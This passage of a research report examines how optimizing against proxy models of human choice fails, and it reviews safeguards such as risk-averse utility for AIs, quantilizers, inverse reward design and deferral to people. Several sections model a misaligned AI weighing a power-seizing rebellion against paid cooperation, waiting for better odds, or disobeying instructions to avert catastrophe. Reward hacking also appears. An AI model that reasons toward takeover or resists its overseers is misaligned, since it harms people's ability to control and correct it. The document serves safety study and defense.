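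In the most closely related experiments, researchers optimize against a model of human choice to influence people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* considers a person who chooses between two options 100 times. The experimenter has 25 rewards to place on each option and wants the person to choose one particular option as often as possible. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place the rewards, and a computer can search them using a formula for how people learn.

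In simulations, a schedule optimized for the correct formula led the simulated person to choose the target option 64% of the time. A schedule optimized for the wrong formula achieved 53%, slightly worse than the 55% achieved by a simple schedule designed without a formula.

Results with real people were more encouraging. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) ran a competition between academic teams to test whether quantitative models could shape behaviour better than qualitative psychological principles. They report that the quantitative approach was the most successful, so a formula for human choice can remain useful when somebody optimizes against it. However, teams needed only to predict choices accurately, not to know what is good for people, and every schedule consisted of the same simple kind of trial.

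### When a proxy stays good enough

Many imperfect proxies still work under strong optimization. In about 81% of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, the true reward did not rise and then fall as optimization increased, and larger agents did no worse than smaller ones with four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies. In the Atari game, larger networks trained to survive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points, because they stayed alive longer. Such proxies work if the actions that raise them most also raise the true reward.

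A designer can also keep the agent close to familiar behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a designer with even a little information about the true reward can construct a proxy that improves on uninformed behaviour, provided the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, a rule for stopping optimization early prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

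Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no ceiling, then weakening the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model can raise true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. For example, if an action with a score of 1 million is not too rare in the original behaviour, an agent can raise its average score by about 1,000 by taking that action once in 1,000 choices. The penalty stays small because the agent's behaviour is otherwise unchanged.

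Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for texts with unusually high scores. If a language model produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03. The text was so improbable that this change would move the model as far from its original behaviour as always picking the best of 1.7 million answers. This suggests that neither reward model gave enormous scores to texts that a language model could easily reach. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they warn that future reward models could have heavier tails.

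Too much caution also limits improvement. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty in their story-writing experiment, the writer's highest score from the reference judge rose from under 400 to 1,122. Optimization was not yet doing harm, and a strong penalty would have prevented most of the improvement.

The amount of search therefore matters as much as the quality of the formula. An agent that helps a client choose among five ordinary pension funds corresponds to the top rows of the investment table, where a rare error does little harm on average. The same formula could be disastrous in an agent that designs its own investments and tests a million of them.

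## What safeguards have been proposed, and how well do they work?

Designers can respond to these failures by choosing a formula based on how it behaves at extreme stakes, testing agents at higher stakes than they were trained on, or limiting what agents may search for and what they may decide alone. Researchers have tried several of these safeguards on language models and simulated agents, but hardly any on an agent whose objective contains a parameter fitted to human data.

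### A formula chosen for its extremes

If no experiment can show which formula is right at extreme stakes, a designer can pick one based on the choices it produces there. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend this for AI systems in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They propose that developers make AIs risk-averse about the money, computing power and other resources the AIs control, with CARA as the target.

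Their concern is an AI with goals its developers did not intend, which might try to seize power to pursue them. Suppose the AI thinks an attempt has a 50% chance of bringing it a fortune of F dollars and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its developers offer x dollars if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. If α is 0.01 per dollar, the two options have these utilities:

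rebelling = 0.5 × (1 − exp(−0.01F)), which is below 0.5 for any F

cooperating = 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x))

Cooperating is therefore better, however large the fortune, if

exp(−0.01x) < 1 − 0.5/0.51 = 1/51

x > 100 × ln(51) = $393.18

So an offer of $394 is enough, even if the fortune is the whole universe. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth as much. In general, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the developers must offer more than

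(1/α) × ln(p / (p − q))

The offer falls to $81 if p is 90% and rises only to $622 if p is 50.1%. But if p is no higher than q, no offer is large enough.

This works because CARA utility has a ceiling. For a fortune of $1 trillion, an AI that maximizes its average payoff would demand about $980 billion, as would one with Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88. An AI with logarithmic utility and a background wealth of $60 would still demand about $630 billion.

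The same CARA agent refuses any coin flip that could lose $70, whatever the prize. The argument from Rabin's theorem relies on such refusals being absurd in people, but here the designers want them. Thornley and MacAskill call CARA "a bad model of human preferences but a good alignment target".

They do not think the exact value of α matters much. If it is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer is 10,000 times larger, about $3.9 million, which might still be affordable to offer a very capable AI. But an α that is too high can lead the AI to steal. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if α is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07.

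A CARA agent's choices do not depend on its wealth, so the AI does not take more risk as it gets richer, and its trainers can grade its answers without knowing what it owns. Considering many gambles together does not make it less cautious either. Samuelson's argument about repeated bets applies exactly to a CARA agent, so if it refuses one bet, it also refuses a thousand independent copies.

That consistency would be expensive if the agent managed a client's money, because with α at 0.01 it would refuse Samuelson's favourable bet every time. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge funds already use bonuses to persuade cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money, and developers could pay AIs similarly.

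Thornley and MacAskill derive a payment rule for training in which the employer raises the pay faster than the result improves, so that the AI's utility rises linearly with the result. With α at 0.01, the employer could pay $60 for a half success and $230 for a full one, which gives utilities of about 0.45 and 0.90. The AI would then be indifferent between a certain half success and an even chance of a full success. But the employer must be able to measure success, which Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge is hard for work such as safety research. They suggest paying later, once people can judge the work, and auditing parts of it.

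### Objections to a ceiling without a floor

CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, and it falls exponentially as losses grow. With α at 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain has a utility above 1. The agent therefore refuses a near-certain fortune of any size if it comes with a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000, which is an average loss of only two thousandths of a cent.

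An AI with little money cannot lose $2,000, but it might also be risk-averse about human welfare, or anything else it values that can go badly wrong. Thornley and MacAskill warn that such an AI might disobey a sensible instruction because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. In the worst case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse fate. They advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare unless rules, laws and human instructions constrain that goal.

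Thornley and MacAskill argue that payment can also deter an AI that is terrified of catastrophe from seizing power to prevent one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that only a successful takeover would prevent. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, because half of all attempts fail. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but the AI also has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can spend on undoing some of the damage. Under the formula, $394 divides the badness of a catastrophe by about 51, so the 10.2% chance of a catastrophe with payment counts as 0.2%. Adding the 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without payment gives a total just under the 10% from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

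The margin is tiny, and the argument assumes that the payment would still arrive and buy something useful after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe destroyed the payment system, the AI would have a reason to rebel.

The proposal also does not protect against an AI that is almost certain it would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope that developers can first pay weaker AIs to reveal their real goals and help with safety research. A patient AI might wait until its chances improve. But it would have to value that later opportunity more than the pay it could collect in the meantime, which CARA makes less likely.

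### Does caution learned at $100 survive at higher stakes?

Developers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with an α of 0.01 determined the right answers. They then offered the model choices with astronomical prizes. The stakes spanned 98 orders of magnitude, while the total wealth of the world is only about 13 orders of magnitude more than $100.

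Before training, the model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2% of the time at astronomical stakes. Training on worked answers raised the rate to around 70%, with or without extra questions in which several options tied for best. Direct preference optimization raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other small models. A version of the abstract on the conference page for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives 65% to 67% for the two kinds of worked-answer training and 46% for direct preference optimization, and reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen but better on Llama.

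This is a large change for such a small amount of training, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough to serve as a reliable failsafe. If an AI cooperated 70% of the time and each choice were independent, it would cooperate ten times in a row only 3% of the time.

High scores also don't prove that a model has learned the CARA curve. Dhoot and colleagues reproduce a benchmark question in which the AI has $70,000 in the bank. One option gives an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The other gives a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. CARA favours the first option, even though it pays about $665,000 less on average. With a possible loss this large, CARA amounts to picking the option less likely to bring ruin, so a model could answer correctly using that rule alone.

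Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They wrote a short constitution, a list of statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", which also specified CARA with an α of 0.01. They gave it to one copy of a model as an instruction and trained a second copy to respond like the first without the instruction. The training used open-ended decisions about subjects such as personal finance and charity, and excluded the benchmark's format of menus of options with numerical probabilities.

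The researchers did this with two Qwen models and two Gemma models, with between 9 billion and 31 billion parameters. The Gemma models learned to act almost exactly like the copy with the constitution, while the Qwen models improved less on the standard benchmark. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen versions made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own format. The 90% and 95% are for the best of twelve constitutions, so a typical constitution would probably do worse. With Gemma, training on the benchmark worked as well or better.

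The general attitude seems to have transferred better than the coefficient. The larger Gemma model was too cautious every time on questions about gambles close to the point where an agent with an α of 0.01 would be indifferent. Adding worked gambles to the constitution usually made the models less likely to cooperate, and describing the model's identity worked better than giving it procedures to follow. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, so adjusting an agent's risk aversion may also change its discount rate.

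### What do models do without such training?

Commercial models have attitudes to risk that nobody set deliberately. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered six language models imaginary coin flips that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times a given average. They raised the average from $10 to $10 million and estimated each model's certainty equivalent at each level.

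| Model | Discount from the average at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | About 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | At most 4% either way | At most 4% either way |
| Llama 4 Maverick | At most 4% either way | At most 4% either way |

Neither a power function nor CARA, the two simplest formulas, describes the first four models. A power function would give the same discount at every level of stakes, while CARA with an α of 0.01 would give a discount of about 1% at $10 and almost 50% at $10 million. As with Holt and Laury's participants, a coefficient fitted at one level of stakes gives wrong predictions at another.

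Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person might test a model with $1,000 of investments before trusting it with their retirement savings, and find that it handles the larger sum differently. Rewording the questions would not have revealed the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same answers to a small gamble however the researchers phrased it, but its attitude to risk still changed with the stakes.

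It is uncertain why models become more cautious as the stakes rise. They may imitate the human caution in their training data, or developers may have made them more careful about serious consequences. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. This supports the second explanation for their overall caution, but does not show why it grows with the stakes.

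None of these results concerns a parameter fitted to human data. Thornley and MacAskill chose an α of 0.01 to illustrate their proposal, and the trainers adopted it. Mikaelson and colleagues measured the models' own attitudes. These tests are easier to score than a test of a human-fitted parameter would be, because a formula that designers choose defines the right answer at any stakes. If designers instead want an agent to act as a particular client would wish, nobody knows the right answers for stakes the client has never faced.

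### Acting cautiously where formulas disagree

Without those answers, a designer can keep every formula that fits the client's choices and have the agent avoid options on which the formulas disagree. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes a similar method. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent estimates how probable each of many possible true reward functions is, then plans to avoid situations where their values vary widely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this reduced both harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in ways the designer did not intend.

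The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that a candidate for the true reward is probable if the written reward leads to behaviour in training that scores well under that candidate. Two candidates that differ only in situations missing from the training environment therefore remain equally plausible, unless the agent already had a reason to favour one. A fitted parameter can be treated as the written reward, and the experiment as the training environment.

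For the participant who valued an even chance of $100 at $38, an even chance of $1 million is worth $69 under CARA, $7,697 under the logarithm and $380,000 under the power function. Under all three formulas, the gamble is better than a sure $50 and worse than a sure $500,000. The agent can therefore make both decisions without knowing which formula is right, even though $1 million is far outside the fitted range.

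Between $69 and $380,000, the formulas disagree, and the agent needs a rule. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, including maximizing the worst-case reward. For this gamble, the worst case is CARA's $69, so the agent would accept a sure $70 instead of an even chance of $1 million. Other reasonable rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Value of the gamble to the agent |
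|---|---|
| Use the lowest of the three values | $69 |
| Use the middle value | $7,697 |
| Use the average value | About $129,000 |
| Keep the largest possible regret as small as possible | About $190,000 |

Under the last rule, the agent considers how much it would lose if each formula were right. If it refuses a sure amount s and CARA is right, it loses s − $69. If it accepts s and the power function is right, it loses $380,000 − s. The two losses are equal when s is about $190,000.

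Keeping several formulas shows where the data leave a choice open, but the designer still has to make that choice. A worst-case rule depends entirely on whichever formula gives the lowest value. Adding a curve that fits the participant's answers equally well but stays flat above $100 reduces the gamble's lowest value to $38. With an average, the formula that gives the highest values dominates the result. If the list included cumulative prospect theory with its median parameters, the average value of some lottery tickets would be infinite.

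Agreement between formulas can also be misleading. None of the three has a term for irreversibility, so they would all favour selling a painting that the client's late mother made and the client now owns, if it brought in an extra $100. Inverse reward design could detect the uncertainty only if the possible reward functions included irreversibility, with a range of weights. An agent that searches long enough may also find options that every formula on its list overvalues.

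### Limiting how hard the agent searches

Another safeguard keeps the formula unchanged but weakens the search for high-scoring options. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. The designer starts with a set of ordinary options, such as those a person might consider, and a probability for each. The agent ranks the options by its formula and picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

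The earlier investment example shows the effect. Its formula gives the highest scores to the one option in 1,000 that would cost the client $500.

| Fraction the agent picks from | Chance of a bad option | Average result for the client |
|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.1% | $49 |
| Top 50% | 0.2% | $74 |
| Top 10% | 1% | $89 |
| Top 1% | 10% | $40 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −$500 |

Picking at random from the top 10% of options gives a better average result than any amount of ordinary search, which earned $85 at best. It also remains safe as the agent becomes more powerful. With a million options, an agent that picked the top option would lose $500, but one that picked at random from the top 10% would still earn $89 on average.

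A quantilizer can make no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original set, so the expected harm can grow by at most the same factor. In the example, a random choice causes an expected loss of 50 cents from bad options, and a q of 10% raises this to $5. A quantilizer's limit applies to every action separately, unlike the usual penalty on language models.

The guarantee depends on how common and how harmful the bad options are in the original set. If each bad option cost $50,000 instead of $500, picking from the top 10% would lose the client about $400 on average. A designer needs this information to choose q well, but the experiment did not provide it. Harm also accumulates with repetition, since an agent that makes 1,000 such choices will pick about ten bad options.

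A quantilizer also gives up some benefits. If the formula has no serious errors, taking the best of a million options would earn the client almost $100, compared with $95 from the top 10%. The difference would be larger in a field such as drug design, where a few options may be worth far more than the rest.

### Handing decisions to people

An agent can also stop and ask a person when a situation goes beyond its evidence. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a form of inverse reward design in which the system asks the user about situations where the reward is highly uncertain. With the three formulas, the agent would consult the client if the alternative to the $1 million gamble were $100,000, but decide for itself if the alternative were $50 or $500,000.

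A simpler rule would let the agent act alone only when an option lies inside the fitted range. For Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, that range covers amounts up to $400 and probabilities between 1% and 99%. The rule would stop the agent from buying a one-in-a-million lottery ticket, even if buying scored higher under every formula on its list. But it would not catch the extra $100 for the painting, which is well inside the range. A range check can cover only the features that the agent records, and the agent may not recognise what makes an option unusual.

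Strong search makes deferral harder because it concentrates on the cases that need human attention. Among a million investments, about 1,000 bad ones would have the highest scores, and a client who saw the agent's proposals in order would have to reject all of them before reaching an ordinary one. The designer could have the agent discard everything outside the range before ranking the rest, but that would also discard new ideas the client might have liked. An automated trader that acts a thousand times a second cannot ask about each decision.

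People's answers are not always reliable either. The client may never have faced a choice about $1 million, and her answer could depend on the options she has just seen, the wording of the question or whether she has just lost money. But she knows about the painting, her family and her other savings without anyone writing a term for them.

The person's answers also provide evidence from outside the fitted range, where a single choice can distinguish two formulas better than hundreds of choices inside it. An agent that asks her a few well-chosen questions could therefore soon need to ask fewer, at least about money. It is unclear how well the agent would then predict her other choices, because researchers have measured transfer error only between fairly similar experiments.

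### Widening the range, and where that stops

The most direct safeguard is to collect data at higher stakes. If researchers offered 20 people a real choice between $220 and a 50% chance of $10,000, and everyone gambled, the experiment would cost about $100,000 on average. With $1 million prizes, it would cost about $10 million. Running it where wages are low would reduce these costs.

Records of insurance, mortgages and pensions cover much larger sums at no such cost. They show what people chose, but usually not which alternatives they considered or how likely they thought each outcome was. Someone who buys expensive insurance may be risk-averse, may overestimate the danger, or may have accepted the first offer. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about people's beliefs to estimate a risk-aversion coefficient, and those assumptions can matter as much as the choice of formula. Television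 game shows state the prizes and often the odds, but both the contestants and the setting are unusual.

Researchers should hold back some of their data for testing. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes up to $100,000 before relying on their caution at higher stakes. Researchers could similarly fit a formula for human choice to small gambles and check its predictions for large ones. A formula that passed would deserve more trust at somewhat higher stakes, but the test would provide little evidence about stakes a million times higher.

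Some cases will remain impossible to test experimentally, such as trillion-dollar prizes and waits of 50 years. No ethics committee would let researchers bankrupt a participant to measure loss aversion. The extinction risk that Jones's planner considers can't be tested either, because no one would survive extinction to record the result.
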